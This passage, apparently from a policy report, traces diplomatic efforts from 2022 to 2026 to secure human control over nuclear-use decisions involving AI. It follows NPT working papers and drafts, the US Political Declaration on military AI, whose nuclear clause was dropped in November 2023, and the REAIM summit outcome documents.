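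Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO, and by May 2024 Indonesia and New Zealand were no longer listed as members of the initiative. Nine of the remaining 14 states rely on US nuclear weapons for their defence, compared with seven of the original 16. The change makes it harder for the group to present itself to Moscow and Beijing as a neutral broker, although its members may have more influence in Washington as allies.

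### From dialogue on technology to a request for human control

In its next paper, *Stepping up efforts* (2024), written for the 2024 session of the Preparatory Committee, the Stockholm Initiative asked "all States" to hold a structured dialogue on how emerging technologies, including AI, affect nuclear risks and how new technologies might reduce them. The members still did not mention human control. Unlike the 2022 request, this one gave the five nuclear-weapon states no particular task on AI. The members added that risk reduction was "not a substitute for disarmament", but critics continued to say it was being used as one.

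The Stockholm Initiative's April 2025 working paper, *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament*, was devoted entirely to technology. The members warned that AI could contribute to misinterpretations through design flaws, biased data, or its interaction with an ongoing conflict. They also warned that a cyberattack could plant false warning signals that convince leaders an attack is imminent. They asked the nuclear-weapon states to "commit or reaffirm their commitment" to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

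The members worded their proposal for human control differently in different parts of the paper. In discussing risks, they proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states jointly promise to keep people involved in, and in control of, any decision that might end in nuclear use. This could cover an officer's judgement that an attack is under way, since a launch might follow. They also wrote that decisions about nuclear weapons "deployment or employment" must remain with humans, which would include moving weapons into position. Their formal recommendation covers only decisions to use the weapons, much like the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima.

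The members welcomed both the Lima sentence and the broader three-power pledge of 2022 without saying which they preferred. A nuclear-weapon state could therefore meet the recommendation by making the narrower promise, which had a diplomatic advantage because China had already accepted something close to it.

The members did not ask any state to keep AI out of NC3. They saw benefits in AI for the NPT, such as searching satellite data for treaty violations. The European Leadership Network counts them among the few delegations that tried to look beyond the risks. They also did not address their request to India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, although they had addressed their broader 2020 call for dialogue to those states.

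Several of their other recommendations would require governments to do more than make a declaration:

- The five should discuss, in the P5 process and with other states, how new technologies affect their NC3 and their decision-making.
- All parties, and the five in particular, should report regularly on what they are doing to reduce the risks of new technology.
- Nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so should conduct "fail-safe reviews", independent checks of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems.
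- The five should refrain from attacking or interfering with other states' NC3.

Regular reports could be more informative than a promise of human control if governments described what they had automated and how staff check the results. The five would probably find it harder to promise non-interference. Some NC3 satellites and communication links also serve conventional forces, so a government might have to spare targets it would want to hit in a conventional war. Outsiders would also struggle to detect an intrusion into another state's network.

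The Stockholm Initiative's third paper of the cycle, *Steps to strengthen negative security assurances to non-nuclear-weapon States* (2025), concerned promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. Argentina, which had signed the technology paper a few days earlier, was not among its 13 sponsors.

The members gave the human-control request little prominence afterwards. In the Stockholm Initiative's NPT statement to the 2026 Review Conference, Norwegian official Hans Christian Kjølseth summarised the technology paper as a call for better understanding, "meaningful steps" to reduce risks and use of the opportunities, without mentioning human control. The members had also not voted as a bloc on General Assembly resolution 80/23 in 2025.

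### How the nuclear-weapon states responded

The nuclear-weapon states gave their clearest replies in private discussions. Paul and Ingram report that representatives of these states told a roundtable that the initiative had helped to restore "an atmosphere of open cooperation" before the 2022 conference. The proposal to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in military doctrine met the most resistance in consultations, but the nuclear-weapon states accepted a version of it in the 2022 draft, which Paul and Ingram call an important concession.

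Paul and Ingram give the group part of the credit for the draft, but they are not neutral, because their organisation helped design the group's method. The roundtable rules also prevented them from naming the officials they heard. Their evidence shows that some of the five were willing to talk to the group, but not that the group changed their policy.

Some of what the group wanted happened. The United States and Russia extended New START in 2021, but Biden had promised to do so before he took office. In January 2022 the leaders of the P5 declared that a nuclear war cannot be won, as Sweden had urged in 2019, although Russia says it initiated that text. *Strategic risk reduction*, a joint P5 working paper of December 2021, was closer to the group's thinking. Opatowski cites it among the documents that treat risk reduction as an interim step that can prepare the ground for disarmament.

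The five nuclear-weapon states have not taken up the Stockholm Initiative's specific proposals on technology in the P5 process. The initiative's members suggested a working group on the subject in 2022, and Shah was still proposing one in April 2026.

By spring 2026, each of the five nuclear-weapon states had endorsed the principle of human control in some form, which largely meets the Stockholm Initiative's formal recommendation. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and China had done so before the group asked. Russia first did so in its 2026 national report, but that came after the General Assembly had voted on resolution 80/23, so the group's paper was at most one of several prompts. The five have never made the joint commitment that the group's members also proposed.

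## Working papers and meetings of the NPT review cycle, 2022 to 2025

The chairs of NPT meetings decide which ideas from the working papers go into a text for all the parties. The parties met four times between August 2022 and May 2025, first at a Review Conference in New York and then at Preparatory Committee sessions in Vienna, Geneva and New York. They did not agree on a substantive text at any of these meetings. The 2022 draft described emerging technology as a source of nuclear risk, and the Chair's 2024 text named AI, but neither mentioned human control.

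### What the 2022 drafts asked for on technology

The 2022 NPT Review Conference first drafted its text in separate parts. Main Committee I reviewed how far states had honoured the treaty's disarmament provisions, while a smaller group, Subsidiary Body 1, drafted new commitments. The conference's *Draft Report of Subsidiary Body 1* (2022), dated 12 August, listed "immediate measures" for the five nuclear-weapon states. Under one of these, the five would take steps to understand and "minimize vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities", and would avoid any action involving such technologies or capacities that could increase nuclear risks.

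The duty would have required a government planning to install a trained model in its early-warning system to ask whether the model's errors could make a mistaken launch more likely and, if so, not to install it. Read literally, the duty was very broad, because almost any change to a nuclear force could increase some risk and a rival could always claim that it did. The text did not mention AI or require a person to take the decision to launch.

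Another draft from the 2022 NPT Review Conference, Main Committee I's text of 16 August, contains nothing on technology. The conference merged the two strands of drafting on 19 August, according to *Documents from the 2022 NPT Review Conference*, a list kept by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors UN meetings. Three full drafts of the final document followed between 22 and 25 August.

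The limit on conduct stayed in the draft for part of that time. *The nuclear order and emerging technologies* (Williams 2024) quotes a version in which the five would "refrain from any actions" of the risky kind. Heather Williams, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counted 27 uses of "technology" in the draft final document, and only the one in this clause concerned the risk of nuclear use or obstacles to disarmament. The clause does not appear in the risk-reduction paragraph of the last text, dated 26 August, so she was probably quoting an earlier version.

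That last text, issued as NPT Review Conference working paper NPT/CONF.2020/WP.77, would only have committed the five to intensify their dialogue with one another and with other states on doctrines, arsenals, the causes of international tension and "the potential implications of emerging technologies". This replaced a duty to avoid risky actions. Drafts of this kind carry no names, so nobody can tell from them who wanted the change.

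The last text added a relevant commitment that Subsidiary Body 1 had not listed, which was that the five would maintain and develop procedures "to increase the time available for decision-making". This would have directly addressed the worry that AI might shorten a leader's deliberation. The three Western powers had promised "sufficient time" in their own paper a month earlier, and the Stockholm Initiative had asked for longer decision times in 2020. But the drafters qualified all the risk-reduction commitments with the words "[w]ithout prejudice to national security", which would have let each government judge how much time its security allowed.

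The description of risk reduction also changed between drafts. On 16 August, Main Committee I wrote that risk reduction "does not legitimize the continued existence of nuclear weapons". By 26 August, that sentence had been replaced by one in which the parties would have affirmed that risk reduction is "neither a substitute nor a prerequisite" for disarmament. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, an American group that favours abolition, called the resulting text's promises to cut stockpiles and report on progress "vague" (LCNP 2022).

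### How the text failed

On the last day, the conference president, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina, asked the parties whether they wished to adopt the draft. According to the NPT Review Conference record of the meeting, Belousov, speaking for Russia, objected mainly to five paragraphs that he considered political, and said Russia had proposed to reword them, not delete them. He also denied that Russia stood alone, saying that many delegations disagreed with parts of the text.

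Mukhatzhanova (2022) gives a different account in *10th NPT Review Conference*, writing that most delegations were disappointed with the draft but that every party except Russia was prepared to join the consensus. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine* lists passages on Ukraine's control over its nuclear plants among those in dispute. The final draft expressed "grave concern" about the Zaporizhzhya plant, which Russian forces had seized, and stressed the importance of control by Ukraine's authorities.

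The two accounts are compatible if other delegations disliked the text but would have let it pass. Nobody in either account objected to the clause on technology. Without the war, the parties would probably have agreed in 2022 to discuss emerging technology, in a text that did not mention AI or human control.

The last draft of the final document called on the five nuclear-weapon states to report on their risk-reduction commitments, including the dialogue on technology, at future sessions of the Preparatory Committee. If the conference had adopted it, delegations in Vienna, Geneva and New York could have asked for those reports. Instead, they had to raise the subject afresh each time.

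### Vienna, 2023

In the NPT Review Conference's *Decision on the next review cycle* (2022), the parties did agree on dates for the three preparatory sessions and the 2026 conference, and they set up a working group to look for ways to improve the review process.

Williams reports that the United States tried to bring emerging technology into the P5 process to reduce risk, but that not all of the five were ready to discuss such sensitive matters. She quotes Alexandra Bell, then a deputy assistant secretary of state, who said in March 2023, a few months before the Vienna session, that irresponsible use of AI "to inform or support nuclear operations" raised serious concerns. Like the three-power pledge, Bell's phrase covered the stages before a decision as well as the decision itself.

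China sent the Vienna session a working paper on nuclear risk reduction, NPT/CONF.2026/PC.I/WP.30. A year later in Geneva, its ambassador, Shen Jian, complained that the Chair had left out some Chinese views. His example from this paper was its call for one state, evidently the United States, to stop deploying a global missile-defence system. At that meeting, at least, he presented nuclear risk as a product of a rival's weapons programmes and did not mention the software in command systems.

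The Chair's summary of the Vienna session remained a draft (NPT/CONF.2026/PC.I/CRP.3). Later speakers cited it mainly for what it omitted about the TPNW.

Williams suggests that the NPT has been slow to deal with technology because its agenda is already full, consensus favours what everyone can accept over what is new, and some delegations could see the subject as a distraction from disarmament. She proposes a working group on science and technology within the treaty's meetings. She also cites as a model the United States' 2022 promise not to conduct destructive tests of missiles fired directly at satellites, which became a UN resolution supported by 154 states. A promise of human control could spread in the same way, from a few governments to many. It would be harder to verify, though, because other states can see the debris from an anti-satellite test but not how a general uses a computer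 model.

### Geneva, 2024: AI enters the Chair's summary

The *Chair's summary* of the 2024 NPT Preparatory Committee (NPT/CONF.2026/PC.II/WP.44) mentions AI by name in a passage on nuclear risk. It records that "some States parties" supported further work by the five nuclear-weapon states on risk reduction, including work to limit the potential for AI and offensive cyber tools "to multiply nuclear risks". This sentence assigns the five a task, as the Stockholm Initiative had done in 2022, but lets them choose the measures. The summary's paragraphs on disarmament and risk reduction do not mention human control.

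Technology also came up when some parties called for a "paradigm shift" in how states discuss nuclear deterrence, with more attention to its risks than to its supposed benefits. They counted "the unknown impact of new and disruptive technologies" among those risks. These parties saw new technology as one more reason to doubt that anyone can manage nuclear weapons safely, while the delegations that wanted further work by the five nuclear-weapon states saw AI as a problem for those states to manage. The Chair did not identify either group.

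The Chair's phrase "some States parties" gives little indication of how many states he meant. Shen Jian told the closing meeting that such labels were hard to get right, and recalled that many states had made a request the Chair credited to only one. Austria's Alexander Kmentt had found the opposite error, a passage in which "some States" referred to a single state. The sentence on AI therefore shows that the subject came up in Geneva, but not how much support it had.

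### Why the Geneva summary carries no agreement

The Chair, Akan Rakhmetullin of Kazakhstan, wanted a factual summary that all parties could adopt, but he had little time. The secretariat circulated his first draft on the evening of 31 July. Because the UN building in Geneva was closed the next day, he consulted the regional groups separately, then sent out a revised version early on 2 August. The committee met at 11.15 that morning and finished by 1.20 p.m., according to the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2024).

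Eighteen speakers commented. The Arab states urged the committee to adopt the revised text despite its gaps, but most of the others wanted changes, some of them contradictory. Russia wanted to delete the paragraph on the Zaporizhzhya plant, while Ukraine wanted it to refer to Russian aggression. Iran demanded the removal of any reference to its nuclear programme.

The most widely shared complaint came from states without nuclear weapons and was about disarmament. Hassan, the Egyptian delegate, described what he called a familiar pattern, in which a chair's first draft reflects the majority, the nuclear-weapon states press for changes in private, and a weaker text reaches the floor. He pointed to a sentence that had encouraged the states with the largest arsenals to take special responsibility, which the revised draft presented as a request from only "some States parties". Brazil objected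 that the Chair had copied the views of individual nuclear-weapon states word for word. Mexico said that arguments in favour of deterrence had no place in an NPT document. Hassan also remarked that the nuclear-weapon states could look on comfortably. The silence of France, the United Kingdom and the United States fits that remark, but Russia and China both complained about the text.

This account comes from only one side, but it resembles what happened to the technology clause in 2022, when the last draft replaced the early draft's duty to act with a duty to talk.

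Rakhmetullin concluded that the text would not reach consensus and issued a summary under his sole authority. Its first paragraph states that it is "not agreed language nor does it reflect consensus", so a state cannot quote the sentence on AI as something the parties accepted. Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and New Zealand had asked him to return to his first draft if he published on his own authority. The published version still kept several passages they had criticised, including the weakened sentence on large arsenals and a claim that the TPNW is not an "effective measure" for disarmament.

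No speaker objected to the sentence on AI, and none asked for it to go further.

### New York, 2025

The third session was meant to give the Review Conference a set of agreed recommendations. In a paper written for this session, the Stockholm Initiative asked the five nuclear-weapon states to commit to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. After two weeks and some final closed-door negotiations, the committee adopted no recommendations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* (2025). It also did not adopt the Chair's draft decision on strengthening the review process. The parties settled the dates and place of the 2026 conference, elected Viet Nam to preside over it and approved a procedural report.

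The immediate reason the committee did not endorse the request for human control is the consensus rule. Reaching Critical Will blames the five nuclear-weapon states and "a handful of their friends" for refusing to carry out their legal duty to disarm. This explains why the parties start negotiations so far apart, but not which state refused which paragraph in May 2025. The Geneva debate also showed that states without nuclear weapons reject texts too, for reasons that include Iran's nuclear programme and the wording on safeguards. The request went forward to 2026 only as the position of the states that had signed the paper.

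### Allies, the Non-Aligned group and the New Agenda Coalition

The table follows the requests on technology from one document to the next.

| Date | Who wrote it | What the five should do about technology | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States | Nothing specific | Promise by the three, covering actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions |
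| 12 August 2022 | Subsidiary Body 1 | Minimise vulnerabilities and avoid actions that could increase risk | None |
| 12 August 2022 | Stockholm Initiative and supporters | Discuss AI and cyber tools, perhaps in a working group | None |
| 26 August 2022 | President of the Review Conference | Hold a dialogue on the implications of emerging technology | None |
| 2024 | Stockholm Initiative | Join a dialogue of all states on technology, including AI | None |
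| August 2024 | Chair of the Geneva session, reporting some parties' views | Work further on reducing the risks from AI and cyber tools | None |
| April 2025 | Stockholm Initiative | Report on measures taken, review the safety of weapons and leave others' NC3 alone | Commitment by all five, covering decisions to use nuclear weapons |

The requests did not become steadily more specific. The firmest duty on technology appeared in the first two weeks of the 2022 conference and was gone before it ended. The request for human control came almost three years later, from a group whose members mostly rely on American nuclear weapons.

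These allies want the weapons that protect them to stay under reliable control, and they can ask for that without asking Washington to give the weapons up. But they have not always connected AI with command and control. South Korea, with BASIC and the UN disarmament office, submitted a working paper of recommendations from young and early-career experts to the 2022 NPT Review Conference (NPT/CONF.2020/WP.74). Its section on non-proliferation lists AI alongside 3D printing among technologies that have "the potential to facilitate nuclear proliferation". The concern there is that AI could help a new state acquire nuclear weapons, which is a different problem from the use of AI by states that already have them.

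The Non-Aligned states, the largest group in the treaty, had other priorities. Speaking for them in Geneva, Indonesia's ambassador, Ruddyard, listed eight matters that he said the Chair had treated inadequately, including slow progress on disarmament, nuclear guarantees to allies, no-first-use policies and restrictions on exports of nuclear technology. He did not list AI. Since he was listing faults in the text, the group may have been content with its one sentence on AI. But the group also regards nuclear guarantees as contrary to the spirit of the treaty, so it has little reason to spend effort on how carefully the guarantors handle their weapons.

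All six members of the New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) spoke in the same debate, and none mentioned AI. Ireland and New Zealand did reject any wording that sorts nuclear threats into responsible and irresponsible ones, because it makes some of them sound legitimate. This objection bears on human control because the three Western powers had presented their pledge on it as one of several "responsible practices" for nuclear-weapon states. A coalition member could easily extend the objection to that pledge and refuse to praise a state for how it runs an arsenal it should be dismantling.

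Mexico found a way to ask for human control without giving such praise when it took the subject to the General Assembly in 2025.

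## The nuclear clause dropped from the US Political Declaration

The United States tried to extend the three Western powers' promise of human control over nuclear weapons to every state two years before Mexico raised the issue at the General Assembly. In February 2023 it included their wording in its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It had removed that wording by November, and dozens of governments have endorsed the revised text.

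### Who wrote the declaration and what endorsing it involves

The State Department's arms control bureau released the declaration on 16 February 2023, the last day of the first REAIM summit in The Hague. Much of the content came from the Pentagon. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law, the declaration carried over the Department of Defense's 2020 ethical principles for AI and NATO's similar principles.

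American diplomats offered this approach as an alternative to a treaty. Many governments and campaign groups want a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. The United States opposes one and prefers non-binding guidance on applying existing law. An official of the campaign Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". Some governments therefore had a reason unrelated to nuclear weapons not to join it.

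Endorsing the declaration creates no new legal obligation for a government, as Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in a commentary. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the declaration. In the November version, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents as *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), endorsing states make a political commitment to apply the listed measures to their own military AI. They also agree to make this commitment public, to release "appropriate information" on how they apply the measures, to keep discussing them with one another and to promote them to other states. The declaration provides no means of checking whether they do so.

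### The two versions side by side

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* prints all twelve measures in the February version. The second is the nuclear clause, which said that states should keep "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

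Except for its opening, this sentence comes from the 2022 working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The declaration changed the paper's "we will" to "States should", which turned a promise by three nuclear powers about their own forces into a rule for every state, including those with no nuclear weapons.

Reporters noticed the clause at once. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* described it as a central proposal of the declaration. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* reported that it would keep AI from any involvement in nuclear use. That was an overstatement, because the clause was no stricter on this point than the 2022 pledge.

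The table compares the two versions where they differ in substance.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use | Nothing |
| Human judgement | Staff exercise appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Staff exercise appropriate care |
| National principles | Armed forces adopt, publish and implement them | Armed forces adopt and implement the declaration's own |
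| International law | "Effective steps", such as legal reviews | "Appropriate steps", such as legal reviews; states also consider using AI to protect civilians |
| Senior oversight | All military AI with high-consequence applications | Military AI with high-consequence applications |
| Openness to audit | Methods, data and documents are auditable | They are transparent to, and auditable by, the state's own defence staff |
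| Training | Staff understand what a system can and cannot do | The same, partly in order to reduce automation bias |
| Failures | Systems can detect unintended consequences, and people can switch them off | "Appropriate safeguards", with these abilities as examples |
| Exports | States discuss how to apply the practices to exports of military AI | Nothing |

The November revision cut the number of measures from twelve to ten. It dropped the nuclear clause and moved the measure on continued discussion among states to the undertakings at the end of the text, without its sentence on exports. The revised text still contains the commitment to continued discussion, although Depp (2024) writes in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that the revision abandoned it.

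Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers every other edit either an improvement or very minor. The mention of automation bias is an improvement, particularly for nuclear warning, where an officer may have only minutes to question a machine's reading. Depp does not discuss the loss of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Without that phrase and the nuclear clause, the November version contains noticeably less about what people must decide, though it still requires a "responsible human chain of command and control" and training that lets staff make informed judgements.

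The November version does not exempt nuclear forces either. Steene and Jenks say that "military AI capabilities" include systems that support leaders' decisions and systems that fuse intelligence and surveillance data, and early warning relies on both. A model that classifies heat signatures for a nuclear command would surely count as a high-consequence application. A nuclear-armed state that endorses the declaration has therefore made a political commitment that senior officials should oversee such a model, engineers should test it rigorously throughout its life, and its operators should know its limits. It has not committed to human control over the steps that lead to a launch.

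### Why the clause went

The best-documented explanation for the clause's removal comes from Bonnie Jenkins, then the US under secretary of state responsible for arms control, who spoke at the launch of the revised declaration on 13 November 2023. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites her remarks and attributes the removal to consultations with allies, which suggested that AI in nuclear forces needed "much more discussion". This account does not say which allies had doubts or what they disliked.

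Depp reports a more specific reason, that many of the signatories were reluctant to agree to constraints on nuclear weapons because they thought doing so would legitimise the weapons. He names no government, but the claim is plausible for some endorsers. Austria and Ireland, which both endorsed the version without the clause, belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Ireland is also a member of the New Agenda Coalition, which had objected in 2022 to risk reduction that has no direct link to abolition.

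An objection in principle to wording that treats nuclear weapons as legitimate is a less likely motive for most of the other endorsers. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) named 45 endorsers besides the United States. Apart from France and the United Kingdom, 29 were members of NATO or American allies in Asia and the Pacific that rely on US nuclear weapons for their defence. A government that wants an ally's nuclear protection can hardly object to such wording in principle. It might still prefer to avoid the subject because its voters dislike nuclear weapons, or because it would rather discuss them privately with Washington. This is a guess, but it would fit the cautious phrase "much more discussion" better than an objection in principle does.

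The timing suggests that the United States dropped the nuclear clause to gain more signatures. In *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, published in April 2023, CNAS called the declaration a unilateral statement and urged Washington to bring in its closest allies. According to the American Journal of International Law article, the State Department had still announced no endorsing states in October. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced more than 30 at once. Depp writes that the United States had to give up important provisions on nuclear safety to reach this level of agreement.

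The timing is limited evidence that dropping the nuclear clause attracted signatories. Su and colleagues call the February text a preliminary version and say that Washington opened the declaration for endorsement in November. If so, the procedure may partly explain the lack of endorsements in the first eight months. Even France and the United Kingdom did not publicly endorse the February version, and the clause can hardly have deterred them, since they had already made the same nuclear promise. The drafters also changed nearly every other measure in the same revision, so nobody can isolate the effect of dropping the clause on the number of signatures.

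The United States seems to have kept the clause until late in the process. In September 2023, during the opening weeks of the General Assembly, Jenkins still listed human control over nuclear use among the principles she hoped other countries would adopt. This account comes from *The Road to Responsible AI in the Military Arena*, a commentary by VOA, the US government's broadcaster. Either the negotiators dropped the clause in the following weeks, or she was describing the published text while colleagues were already working on a new version.

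### Whether states without nuclear weapons could endorse it

Jenkins was answering the obvious objection that a state without nuclear weapons commits to nothing by promising to control them. Endorsing states apply the declaration's measures to the military AI they develop, deploy or use. Singapore has no nuclear decisions to inform or execute, so it would have had nothing to implement under the nuclear clause, and a long list of such endorsers could have made the norm look stronger than it was. China and Russia, the states whose behaviour mattered most, had not endorsed the declaration.

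Jenkins replied that it is important for countries to adopt the norm "even if they don't have nuclear weapons", because wider adoption makes it more of a real norm for everyone. The clause's wording supports her, since "states should" expresses a view about how states ought to behave, and a government can hold that view about weapons it does not own. Most of the states that backed the 2022 UN resolution on anti-satellite tests had no anti-satellite missiles either. Endorsing the clause would also have given states without nuclear weapons a text to cite to those that have them. The Stockholm Initiative wanted roughly the same thing when it asked the five nuclear-weapon states for a commitment in 2025.

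Some of these states are also more directly involved than the objection implies. The clause covered actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision, and American early warning depends partly on a radar in Greenland, which is Danish territory. Denmark could reasonably care how much of the process between that radar and the President is automated.

The objection about legitimacy is harder to answer, because it concerns what a state would be accepting. The clause called the use of nuclear weapons a matter for "sovereign decisions". The prohibition treaty bans any use, so a party to it that endorsed that phrase would have been describing as a sovereign right something it regards as illegal. The three Western powers had at least added to their 2022 paper that risk reduction does not replace disarmament obligations. None of the February declaration's twelve measures contained such a reservation.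 Adding one, or addressing the clause only to states that have nuclear weapons, might have made it easier for Austria or Ireland to agree.

Many governments could apparently accept the promise itself. More than 60 countries later endorsed the document of the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, which contained almost the same wording.

### Endorsers, and the search for another place for the clause

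The declaration had no announced endorsers in October 2023. Steene and Jenks count 32 on 1 November, while Depp gives 31, probably because he leaves out the United States. At the launch in mid-November, the State Department listed 45 endorsers besides the United States. Vergun (2023) gave 47 about a week later in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, a Pentagon news report. Su and colleagues give 54 in March 2024 and 58 by that November.

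The nuclear-armed states on the November 2023 list were the United States (the sponsor), France and the United Kingdom, the same three that had made the promise in 2022. China and Russia were absent, and Depp found in March 2024 that India, Israel and Pakistan had not signed. By then, dropping the clause had therefore brought in no other nuclear-armed state. It had not persuaded the New Agenda Coalition as a group either, since Ireland was the only one of its six members on the list.

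Dropping the clause made little difference to American forces, because Biden's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already promised to keep a human in the loop. Depp regretted the omission because of the other nuclear-armed states, and proposed that Washington pursue the clause among the five nuclear-weapon states through the P5 process. If China and Russia refused, he suggested, the three Western powers could seek support for their 2022 promise among the other NPT parties. He also wanted India, Israel and Pakistan to join that promise or adopt similar national policies.

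The State Department appealed publicly to China and Russia in May 2024, when Paul Dean, an official in its arms control bureau, told reporters that the United States "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*. He described the commitment more narrowly than the dropped clause had, saying that only a human being would make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi agreed on a similarly narrow statement in Lima six months later.

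The endorsing states began holding the regular meetings that the declaration had promised. The State Department hosted the first on 19 and 20 March 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The declaration allows endorsing states to "establish additional measures", so they could have restored a nuclear clause at these meetings. Kimball noted in July 2026 that the published text still lacks one.

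### The declaration under Trump

The declaration depended heavily on American diplomacy, which has faded since January 2025. *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs institute, describes a rapid shift in US policy on military AI from multilateral leadership to a more isolationist attitude. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* refers to the training and assistance "previously done" under the declaration and suggests that the REAIM summits take over some of it.

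Washington appears to have left the declaration published but stopped promoting it, and Kimball does not report that it has been withdrawn. The administration's stated objection to international rules on AI does not fully explain this neglect. When the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI in November 2025, it warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association. The declaration is far from such a regime, because its guidelines are voluntary, the Pentagon helped to write them, and each government supervises itself.

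The administration has been more willing to make the nuclear commitment for the United States alone. Its 2026 report to the NPT parties uses the words "informing and executing", which the State Department removed from the declaration in 2023.

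## The REAIM summits of 2023, 2024 and 2026

The outcome document of the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in Seoul, included a nuclear clause in almost the same words as the one the United States had cut from its Political Declaration ten months earlier. Sixty-one governments supported the document. The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, less than a year and a half later, and its outcome document did not mention nuclear weapons.

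### Who runs REAIM and how governments endorse its documents

The Dutch government started REAIM. Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traces the first summit to a 2021 motion in which the Dutch parliament asked ministers to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. The ministers instead set up a looser forum. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), they wanted to widen the discussion from autonomous weapons to military AI as a whole, and to include people from outside government. South Korea co-hosted the first summit, in The Hague, and hosted the second. Spain hosted the third. Companies, academics and campaign groups attend alongside ministers and officers.

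The host presents an outcome document at the end of the summit, and each government decides whether to endorse it. There is no vote. A government that dislikes one paragraph can decline to endorse the document. Governments can add their endorsements for months afterward, so counts of endorsers depend on the date.

Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, has never taken part in the summits. The organisers did not invite it because of its invasion of Ukraine. In Geneva in June 2026, Russian delegates called REAIM "destructive" and described it as an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else. This criticism ignores why Russia was excluded, but Russia can still object that it had no part in whatever the summits agree about nuclear weapons.

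### The Hague, February 2023: no word on nuclear weapons

The Call to Action, the outcome document of REAIM (2023), has 25 points, none of which refers to nuclear weapons. The closest the endorsing governments came was a general undertaking to "ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when armed forces use AI. They also stressed human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". Those words fit the case of a president with a few minutes to weigh a missile warning, but the governments did not apply them to it in the document. They also worried about adopting AI too slowly as well as too hastily, since a state that adopts it late may be at a military disadvantage.

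At the closing session of the 2023 summit, Dutch foreign minister Hoekstra put the number of endorsing countries at more than 60 (*Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, 2023). *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of GC REAIM, an expert commission that the Dutch launched at the same summit, gives the number as 58. Courthouse News reported that twenty of the attending countries had not signed by the end of the second day, for unclear reasons.

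China endorsed the 2023 Call to Action, though some later press reports wrongly say it stayed out that year as well as in 2024. The Call to Action is the only REAIM document that both the United States and China have endorsed, and it does not address nuclear weapons. The United States published its own declaration on the same day, which did address them, but no other country had endorsed that declaration at the time.

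### The Seoul paragraph

The Seoul summit met on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Over 90 states sent representatives to the ministers' roundtable, and 61 supported the document the summit adopted at its close, according to the South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The commission later counted 63 supporting states.

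The Blueprint for Action, the outcome document of REAIM (2024), addresses weapons of mass destruction in the fifth of its 20 paragraphs. Most of that paragraph concerns proliferation, particularly the danger that AI could help states or terrorist groups acquire such weapons. At the end, the governments call it "especially crucial" to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons, "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons".

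The paragraph reuses the wording of the three-power pledge of 2022, so it has the same scope. It covers the steps that inform a decision as well as the launch order, and it again leaves "critical" undefined. It is not connected to the rest of the document. The document lists military uses of AI that deserve particular attention from policymakers just above the paragraph, such as AI-enabled weapons, cyber operations and decision support in combat. The list omits early warning and nuclear command, although it gives only possible examples.

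The strength of the wording changed more than its scope. It was "we will" in 2022 and "States should" in February 2023, but in Seoul the governments only invited everyone concerned, including companies and universities, to stress that human control is crucial. That sentence expresses an opinion and commits no one to act, although the drafters could have written a commitment, since in three other paragraphs of the REAIM Blueprint the governments "commit" to further discussions, cooperation on capacity-building and continued dialogue. A nuclear-armed state that endorsed the Blueprint and then handed a critical step to software would contradict a view it had supported, but it could deny breaking a promise.

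The softer verb suits states without nuclear weapons, which would have had nothing to implement under the American clause. To endorse the Seoul text, a state such as Singapore only had to agree that human control matters.

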